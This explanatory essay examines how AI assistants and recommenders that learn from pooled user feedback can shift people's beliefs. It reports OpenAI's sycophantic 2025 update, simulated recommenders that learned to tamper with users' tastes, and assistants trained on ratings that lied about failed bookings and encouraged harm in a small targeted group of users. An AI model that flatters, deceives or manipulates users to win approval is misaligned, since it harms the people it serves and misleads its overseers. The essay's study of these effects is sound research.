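An assistant can pool what it learns about people in the language model itself, through training on their feedback. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had used its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, so one person's approval of a reply could slightly change the replies everyone else received. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the ratings probably contributed, together with other changes. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its stated release date.

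Some companies do this much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, turns users' reactions to its coding assistant into reward signals and uses them to adjust the whole model. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In an earlier post about a smaller model that suggests the next edit, the company called its approach unusual and said that most other providers released new models only every few months. Programming suits this method because the company can check whether people keep the code, whereas it has no equally good check on advice about a road charge.

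Developers have plenty of material for such training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the May 2025 privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. The policies were often vague, so they don't show how much any particular chat affected the training.

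One person may still have a noticeable influence on a system that pools millions of reactions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on small open models that one user's votes could change what a shared model told everyone, including about facts. The experiments did not include the filters and checks that a large company might apply. Even honest votes carry limited information. Users surveyed for *Constraining Participation* (2024) mostly used ChatGPT's feedback buttons to comment on its performance, and less often to report bias or harm.

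Companies can combine shared training with experiments. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results, to train a language model to write advertisements, and ran A/B tests of it. Unlike Yahoo's bandit, which could only choose among articles people had written, a system like Meta's can write the next version to test.

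Models can also pool opinions without collecting feedback. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) points out that when a writing assistant inserts an opinion into people's texts, that opinion becomes more common in the data that developers use to train later models.

However, personalisation does not always require pooling. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that stores about 32,000 numbers for each user separately from the shared model. For people with long histories, the system can learn from new feedback by changing only their own numbers. People with short histories may also benefit from changes to the shared model, for the same reason that the new student's email agent needed advice. Even separate profiles can group people. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which users with similar preferences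 can gradually develop similar profiles, much as they do in collaborative filtering.

### Agents that talk to each other

The 1994 email agents pooled what they had learned by sending each other messages. One agent described a situation, and another replied with a prediction and a level of confidence. Modern agents could do the same in much richer language.

Personal filters could pool what they learn using existing protocols. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, lets an agent read a description of another agent's skills, send it a task, exchange messages and receive the result. The agents can belong to different companies and don't have to reveal their memory or internal workings. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, introduced in 2024, connects an assistant to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. If two people's assistants can write to the same database, they can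 leave information there for each other.

These protocols carry information, but they do not make agents learn from it. Suppose the courier's assistant asks a car park's agent for a space at 9 a.m. The car park's agent receives the courier's arrival time, and its owner may store that with thousands of similar requests. Neither agent gets better at persuading anyone unless a developer has built it to remember and use such exchanges. Google's Daily Brief and OpenAI's dots don't need to consult other people's agents to be useful. For now, a company that wants to pool what its assistants learn can do so more easily without these protocols, since it already runs all of the assistants.

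### People who disclosed nothing

Pooling lets a company guess things that a person never told it. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) gives a simplified example: an advertising company might classify someone who often visits websites about cars and football as a male sports enthusiast.

In an invented example, an app asks its users whether they have asthma, and 8% of those who answer say yes. Among respondents who check the pollen forecast every day and read about exhaust fumes, 60% say yes. The teacher skips the question but does both. The app can estimate the teacher's chance of having asthma at about 60%, provided that people who skip the question resemble those who answer it. Guessing that such people have asthma would be wrong for four in ten of them. An advertiser might accept that error rate because 60% is much higher than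 8%.

The teacher cannot prevent this by refusing to answer, because the rule comes from other people's answers. Hiding the reading habits would help, but even a little information is useful. In *InitGen*, adding location and profile details available when the assistant opened, before the user had asked for anything, raised the click rate by 11.6%.

### What privacy techniques can prevent

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. A phone downloads the current model, trains it on the data stored there and sends back only the changes. A server averages the changes from many phones and sends out the improved model. Google has used this to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard.

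The company then never needs a central store of everybody's messages, so nobody can steal one. The changes can still reveal something about the data behind them, unless the system also hides or blurs each phone's contribution. The result is still a shared model, and if it has learned which headlines make drivers angry, it will work just as well as one trained in a data centre.

Differential privacy addresses the leak by adding random noise. In its basic form, it guarantees that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A similar guarantee can protect a single answer. For example, an app could ask its users whether they support the road charge and have each phone secretly flip a coin. On heads, the phone sends the true answer, and on tails, it sends a random yes or no, so nobody who sees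 a single "yes" can be sure what that person thinks. A supporter's phone sends "yes" 75% of the time and an opponent's 25% of the time. These probabilities differ by a factor of three, so ε is about 1.1.

The app's owner can still measure support across the city. If real support rises from 50% to 51%, the share of phones that send "yes" rises from 50% to 50.5%. The measured change is half as large, so detecting it takes 160,000 people in each group instead of 40,000. That may be too many for a small organisation, but not for a large platform.

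Both techniques protect people against exposure. They were not designed to stop a company from learning what influences a population, or from using that knowledge on someone who never took part. The conclusion that the teacher probably has asthma comes from a pattern among people with certain habits, and differential privacy is designed to allow such conclusions because medical research and ordinary statistics also depend on them.

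### Shared data and separate goals

Filters can learn from the same data without pursuing a common goal. The courier's feed and the teacher's feed use the same numbers for the angry video, but each ranks posts by what its own user is likely to respond to. The formula does not include average opinion in the city. Two rival campaigns could use the same pooled data to push people in opposite directions.

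People choose what a system or an experiment should maximise. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on controlled experiments, explains that Microsoft weighs revenue against measures of users' experience in its search engine, Bing, because maximising revenue alone could fill its pages with advertisements. Somebody could use such a system to steer opinion by adding support for the road charge to the things it maximises. A system that maximises engagement could also push opinion against the charge by accident, if posts opposing it got more engagement.

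An owner can coordinate filters without pooling any data, by adding the same instruction to every copy of an assistant. Pooling would help the owner find out whether the instruction worked and on whom. To coordinate without being told to, agents would need a common aim and a way to communicate.

A shared model can make the same mistake everywhere at once, even without a common aim. OpenAI's sycophantic update affected every conversation that used it. A hundred assistants with separate training would probably have gone wrong at different times and in different ways, and their users could have compared them.

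## Can a filter learn to change its user without anyone intending it?

A shared model that learns from people's reactions can pick up habits that nobody chose, like the fictional email helper that learned to make its users nervous. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that story for *TASRA*, had already made the general claim in *Human Compatible* (2019). A system rewarded for each click can get more clicks by finding items that suit its user better, or by changing the user into somebody whose clicks are easier to win. People with strong, settled tastes are more predictable than people who might like anything, so such a system may end up making its users more predictable instead of serving them. It only has to discover by trial and error that some sequences of items bring in more clicks than others, which can happen without the engineers wanting it or the software having any concept of an opinion.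 *TASRA* calls an extreme version "racketeering", in which a system creates new problems for its users so that they rely on it more.

### Clicks now and clicks later

Suppose an app will show the courier one item today and another next week. It can start with item A or item B.

| First item | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click later | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
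| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A short-sighted ranker counts only the next click and picks A, while a long-horizon ranker adds up both clicks and picks B. Designers can set a ranker anywhere between the two by multiplying later clicks by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The ranker then picks B if 0.3 + 0.9γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which happens when γ is above 0.5.

B could be the first lesson of a chess course, which is a little dull today but leaves the courier wanting the second. With the same numbers, it could also be a post claiming that the council secretly hates drivers, which sounds far-fetched at first but makes every later post on the subject hard to resist. Both would get the same score, and a rule against all influence on users would ban the chess course too.

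A ranker can learn the figure of 0.9 only by pooling the records of many people who saw B.

### Tests on simulated users

The four main experiments on this question, published between 2020 and 2024, are all simulations. Trying to manipulate real people would be hard to justify, and researchers cannot directly observe a person's true preferences to check whether they have changed. Simulations can show what a learning algorithm does if users respond in a certain way, but not whether real people respond that way.

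In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied a system whose only task was to predict clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better, by changing people's interests, or by driving away people who are hard to predict. In their simulated news service, seeing an article made users more interested in that kind of article, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Users' interests therefore drifted no matter which system ranked the articles, and the researchers tested whether the training method could make the drift worse.

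The researchers trained 20 copies of the system in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only to predict the current click. With this selection step, the predictions became more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, usually until only one type remained.

A simpler test helps explain why. In a repeated game, cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, much like item B. A system that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and without the selection step the systems almost never did. With selection among a large number of copies, they often did. A copy that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that never does scores −0.5, so the selection step copied the cooperators, although no individual copy took future rewards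 into account. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the algorithm does not respond to it. They found that a seemingly harmless change in training can make an algorithm respond to a hidden incentive. They also tried moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

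Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked at a system that plans ahead. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions to get more engagement later. To detect it, they compare the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect what people want. If the two would ever recommend different things, the first system is tampering.

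Their ranker showed each simulated user 30 political posts, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for the others. The simulation assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans keener on their own. The ranker learned a strategy with three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter, it found out which side the user was on.
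2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked.
3. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side, which now got more clicks than before.

It treated right-wing users the same way with the sides reversed, and left the centrist alone because nothing it showed could change the centrist's clicks. The early timing makes sense. Showing the strongly left-wing user an opposing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1). If 20 posts from the user's own side follow, the opposing post increases total expected clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each by more than 1.5 percentage points. If only two follow, it has to raise the chance by more than 15 points.

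Tampering brought surprisingly little benefit. A crude ranker that chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one earned about as many clicks. Yet whenever Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their system, it learned to tamper again. A company in this position would have to notice the tampering before it could stop it, but would lose almost no clicks by doing so.

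In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to prevent a recommender from learning to change its users' tastes. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy, and some tastes made users more predictable. One of their rankers lost points if users moved away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The table shows total engagement, followed by what the same items would have been worth to users with their original tastes.

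| Ranker | Engagement | Worth by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon ranker got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by showing items that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty removed most of this effect, but engagement fell by 30%, to slightly below the short-sighted ranker's level. The short-sighted ranker had also changed its users a great deal, without any planning.

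Carroll and colleagues then estimated users' changing tastes from records of past choices alone. The estimates were imprecise but put the rankers in the right order, so a company might be able to check a new ranker before releasing it. However, the researchers had deliberately built a world that rewards manipulation. A random feed is also a doubtful standard for how people would naturally change, and penalizing every departure from it would also penalize the chess course. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

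### Assistants that learn whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small LLM assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the assistant's booking tool failed, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

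In another task, users talked about personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise them from clues in their descriptions. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A survey of average users would probably not have revealed the problem either.

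Two remedies had mixed results. Making safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task, the model trained this way replaced the lies with gentle discouragement, such as asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

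The researchers described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to find, but the result held when they left out that clue. Real people probably give less consistent ratings than simulated ones, which would make targeting harder to learn. But real conversations contain far more clues about a person than these short descriptions did.

### Would a short-sighted system be safe?

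Russell's argument may apply to only a minority of systems, because many deployed rankers predict the next click or the next few minutes of viewing and would pick item A. Carroll and colleagues agreed that rankers had traditionally optimised for the short term, but they described long-term optimisation as a growing trend and named YouTube and Meta among the companies leading the work.

Users' own choices also explain much of what looks like manipulation. The courier may click on more posts about the road charge because the council has just voted for it. And if moderate users get bored and leave an app, the remaining users will hold more extreme views on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. Krueger and colleagues' simulation included such departures, so part of the change they measured did not come from influencing anyone's opinions.

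But a company can select for long-term effects even if its rankers cannot plan. Suppose it tries two short-sighted rankers for three months and keeps the one whose users returned more often. If that ranker happened to show more items like B, the company has chosen B without knowing it, and may do so again next quarter. The selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments worked this way. Some harm can arise even without selection for long-term effects. Williams and colleagues' assistants learned to exploit people while looking only one or two steps ahead, because users immediately approved of the assistants' flattery.

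In the news simulation, however, systems with less than 60% accuracy caused less drift with the selection step than without it.

### OpenAI's agreeable update

The sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 had passed this kind of selection. The small number of people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

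In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in an update to GPT-4o. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong.

So training on approval can change a real assistant's behaviour in a way its makers did not want. OpenAI has not published any measurement of whether the update changed its users' beliefs. The company caught the problem quickly because the flattery was blatant. A slight tendency to agree would be much harder to notice by reading conversations. A/B tests are good at detecting slight changes, but the A/B results for this update had looked like an improvement.

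### What agreement does to people's certainty

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that an assistant can make someone more certain of a false belief without telling them anything false. This can happen when the assistant picks examples to fit the user's guess and the user takes them for a fair sample.

Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind some number sequences. The true rule is that the numbers rise, but the user suspects that each number is exactly two more than the last. Suppose also that one in ten of the possible rising sequences goes up by twos. The sequence 4, 6, 8 fits both rules, but it is ten times as likely to turn up under the narrow rule. A user who starts 50% sure of the narrow rule should therefore be 91% sure after one such example and 99% sure after two. A randomly chosen rising sequence would have disproved the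 guess nine times out of ten. In the same way, an assistant could give the courier five true stories of small firms that suffered under a road charge and leave out the firms that did well.

The paper also reports an experiment in which people tried to find a number rule with a GPT model's help. Those who used the model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. The effect was small (d = 0.24, about a quarter of the typical spread between people), and responses varied widely. If the changes followed a bell curve, about four in ten people became less confident. Unlike users of the default model, people who saw random sequences had to deal with examples that contradicted their guess.

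*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested AI advice about disputes with other people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read a scenario and then a reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or disagreed with it. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models. It left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that judges its assistant by return visits would therefore tend to keep the agreeable version. The experiments measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, and those intentions could fade. For attitudes more generally, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval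 Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 experimental paper by Rathje and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made people's views more extreme and left them overconfident.

### How often it happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user, which meant that it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions to the AI. The assistant might confirm a delusion about a government plot in a severe case, or fail to challenge a questionable belief in a moderate one.

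| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
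| The same, society and culture | about 5% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | under 1% |

Anthropic found no meaningful potential for disempowerment in the vast majority of conversations. But it found severe potential for distortion in about 0.076% of them, which would be about 76,000 cases a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. The 5% for society and culture is more relevant to public opinion than the overall average, which is lowered by software development because that makes up about 40% of Claude's use and is rarely affected.

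The figures are rough. They come from one company's product, and about 4% of the AI's ratings differed from a human's by more than one level of severity. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so someone who followed bad advice and regretted it a month later would not appear in the table unless they came back to the same conversation and said so.

In these cases, the user often brought a belief and asked the assistant to confirm it, the assistant agreed, and the user built on the answer. The assistant rarely invented falsehoods outright. This supports the objection that people's own choices drive much of the change, though the assistant could have declined to agree.

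User ratings also matter for training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret. Ratings can therefore show a company the harm that users notice while rewarding harm that they don't. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this came from new models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in an AI.

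The researchers also tested whether training would amplify the problem. They used a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. A Claude model wrote 3,600 test conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies in a trial run. They then generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training Claude with this preference model would probably not have made it much more inclined to validate its users, but it would not have removed that tendency either.

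## How do small effects on individuals add up across a population?

People who looked for a number rule with an agreeable AI became a few points more confident on average, though some probably became less confident. An effect that small hardly matters to any one person, but it could matter to a city if it reaches enough people and pushes most of them the same way.

### When effects cancel

Suppose the road charge goes to a referendum, and 40% of voters use assistants that lean in favour. If the assistants switch 3 in every 100 of these users from No to Yes, the Yes vote rises by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points. The No vote falls by the same amount, so the margin changes by 2.4 points. A charge that would have lost by 51% to 49% would pass by 50.2% to 49.8%. These figures are invented, and only experiments on persuasion can supply realistic ones.

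Suppose half of these users have assistants that lean the other way and persuade equally well. Just as many people change their minds, but the net effect on the vote is zero. If 60% of the users have assistants that lean towards Yes and the rest have assistants that lean towards No, the Yes vote rises by 1.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.24 points. Rival assistants therefore protect the result of a vote much better when their leanings differ than when they are the same.

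A flattering assistant favors the views its user already holds, so it may push the courier's and the teacher's opinions further apart without changing the average. How often this happens may depend on the kind of conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine leading models and found that information about the user always made them more emotionally supportive. It also made them defer more to the user's opinions in debates, but made them more independent when people asked for personal advice.

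### Shared errors

Filters can also make a population's judgement worse without favouring either side. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority is more reliable than its members if each of them is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether the charge will reduce traffic, and each has a 55% chance of being right. On average about 551 of them will be right, and chance typically shifts that number by only about 16, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If all 1,001 instead copy one source that is right 55% of the time, each resident is as likely to be right as before, but the majority is right only 55% of the time.

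Real populations fall somewhere in between. The correlation ρ measures how far any two people's errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. A group of N people then contains this effective number of independent opinions:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 1,001 people and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,001 / 101, or about 10 independent people. Adding more people barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10. The formula strictly applies to the error in an average, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. But a majority of nine independent residents would be right just 62% of the time, which shows how much even a weak correlation can reduce accuracy.

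An accurate assistant could therefore improve everybody's judgement and still make the vote worse. If it raised each resident's accuracy from 55% to 80% but led them all to make the same mistakes, the majority would be right 80% of the time instead of 99.9%. Residents were never fully independent, because they read the same local paper and talked to the same neighbours. The effect on the vote depends on whether AI makes their errors more alike than those sources already did.

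### A population with personal feeds

These sums leave out conversation. A driver who turns against the charge may persuade a colleague, or annoy one into supporting it. Opinion-dynamics models let simulated people influence each other, and De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, added a personal feed to one of the simplest. Applied to the road charge, it works like this:

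1. Each of N people starts out for or against the charge, decided by a coin flip.
2. The computer picks one person at random.
3. With probability λ, that person adopts the opinion their feed shows them. Otherwise they adopt the opinion of another randomly chosen person.
4. The feed multiplies the odds of showing the person their current opinion next time by a number c, which is greater than 1.
5. The computer returns to step 2.

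Suppose c is 2. The courier's feed starts with even odds of showing an opinion for or against the charge. After three updates that each leave the courier opposed to the charge, the odds are 8 to 1, so the feed will show an opinion against the charge 89% of the time.

Without feeds, chance alone eventually brings everyone to agree. In simulations with 500 people, weak feeds made them agree sooner by reinforcing whichever opinion was ahead. Strong feeds kept them split into two camps indefinitely.

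Population size matters because one camp's lead over the other arises by chance. If the feeds learn very quickly, the larger camp wins over the smaller one only if its lead exceeds λ/(1 − λ) by the time each feed has come to favor one side, or 11 percentage points for λ = 0.1. A lead that large can easily arise by chance among 50 people but very rarely does among a million, just as the share of heads tends to be closer to half in a million coin flips than in 50. For λ below one half, De Marzo and colleagues calculated that agreement becomes unlikely in groups larger than about (1 − λ)²/λ⁶.

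| How often people follow their feed (λ) | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 58 million |
| 10% | 810,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 |
| 30% | about 670 |

*Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022) extends the model to more than two opinions. It finds that even very weak personalisation keeps a population divided if the population is large enough.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Random copying produces agreement, and division lasts because the feeds never discard old data. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Nobody in it has any evidence about traffic or asthma, so a city that reached agreement would do so by chance and could be wrong. "Polarisation" here means only that both opinions survive, as they normally do when a city argues about a road charge.

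Division can also arise without personal filters. Moussaïd (2013), in *Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception*, simulated 2,500 people who all drew on the same balanced set of 101 news items about a danger. They gave full weight to items close to their own view and ignored those furthest from it. In conversation, they passed on one of the items they weighted most heavily. Clusters of worried and unworried neighbours still formed. But when people looked up enough items for themselves, they converged on a moderate view. An assistant that makes looking things up easier might therefore reduce division, unless it picks the items to suit its user.

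### Models that learn from people who learned from models

In De Marzo and colleagues' model, each feed learns from one person, whereas a language model learns from many people, some of whom have already learned from it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually make populations confident in false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity, such as how much a road charge will reduce traffic. Each person combines their own rough observations with the AI's answer, which is based partly on what the people believe. Suppose one of them, a courier, guesses that traffic will hardly change. The AI learns from this guess, and the courier then takes the AI's answer as independent support for it. The courier becomes more certain, the AI learns from that certainty, and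 both count the same evidence again.

Let a be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. The group fails to reach the truth, however much evidence it collects, if

(N − 1) × a × b > 1

With 100 people, this happens when a and b are both slightly above 0.1. In numerical tests, groups with a product of 0.9 approached the right answer, while all those with a product of 1.1 settled on a wrong one. However, a wrong answer in this theorem is any that is not exactly right, even if the error is very small.

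The more users an AI has, the less weight it is likely to give to each, so the factor of N − 1 does not by itself make lock-in almost certain for an assistant with a billion users. If the AI simply averages its users' beliefs, a is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes b > 1, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. They also accept that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do abilities that an AI does not get from people, but their model includes neither.

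The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all running on the same small GPT model. The agents took positions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted the authority, which they believed to be an expert but which had taken its beliefs from them. On every topic, the agents' initially varied opinions converged close to one end of the scale. Because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, the experiment shows how lock-in could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

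Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates that they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

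Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. They may have occurred because an update changed which tasks people brought to the model. What someone asks a chatbot about, like what they click on, is also a poor guide to what they believe.

A feedback loop does not always remove variety, either. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the effect on writing style. Suppose one writer prefers formal wording in 20% of sentences and another in 80%, while their shared assistant uses it in 60%. If each writer moves halfway towards the assistant, they end up at 40% and 70%, which narrows the gap between them from 60 points to 30. If developers keep retraining the assistant on what the two write, it settles at 50% and the writers at 35% and 65%. Retraining moves the shared norm but leaves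 the gap at 30 points. The writers stay different because each keeps a preference that the assistant cannot change, whereas the agents in Qiu and colleagues' simulation had no comparable fixed preference.

### Conventions among AI agents

Groups of AI agents can also reach agreement without any central authority. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters. Each agent in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five rounds and did not know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the group had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

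The groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents did not. In a version with only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first round, which chance could explain. By their third round they chose it 56% of the time, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of Qs and Ms. Repeated interactions then amplified the difference. A company that tested its agents one at a time would have missed this bias.

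Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the losing letter, to find out how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Somebody who controlled a few agents, or many fake accounts, might exploit a low threshold, but this experiment tested only arbitrary letters. An agent loses nothing by giving up a convention about letters, unlike a person giving up a political opinion they have defended for years.

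In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may have been reproducing the game's expected outcome from research in their training data. When they showed the instructions to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and recognised that repeating a successful choice was the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models they questioned all interpreted the game as having one opponent. If each pair had stuck rigidly to its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

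The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a memorised script. The dispute matters little for predicting what AI agents will do, since the agents in use were trained on the same research, but it matters a lot if the agents are standing in for people, most of whom haven't read it.

Simulated populations may also be less varied than the people they represent. According to *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), researchers usually check simulated characters one at a time and don't check the variety of the whole group. A model might play a courier and a teacher convincingly, yet produce a thousand residents who are much more alike than a thousand real people. A simulation with this flaw would tend to produce agreement even where real people would disagree. Simulated people also have no job to lose and no child with asthma, so nothing outside the conversation can correct them. These experiments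 can reveal a possible mechanism, but measuring the size of its effect requires studies of real people.

### Does AI make people's opinions more alike?

Most studies of people measure what they write with AI rather than what they believe afterwards. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave an AI assistant to 55 of them, chosen at random. About half of those 55 let it write much of the text, and their essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without AI. These heavy users had chosen to rely on the assistant, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. They were as satisfied with their essays as the other participants were, but said the essays sounded less like them. People who used the assistant only for information or advice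 wrote essays much like those of people without it.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second test. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many directions, but all three models made larger changes in much the same direction, generally towards supporting self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them. A model told to correct only the grammar changed the conclusion to say that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently. The models came from three competing companies, so choosing between them would not have given these students much variety.

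Such shifts can also affect decisions. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference, where a detection tool had classified 21% of reviews as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and importance. In the city, a council that invited letters about the road charge might conclude that residents were more undecided than they were. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues add in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author cares. AI makes that sign unreliable even if every letter is honest.

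The effect is much smaller when AI only comments on people's writing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one assistant or with two. The assistants were told to make suggestions of no more than 50 words. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between different writers' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The two assistants came from different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they also had different roles, such as finding counterarguments and checking evidence. The difference in roles, rather than in companies, may have preserved the variety. People with two assistants were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

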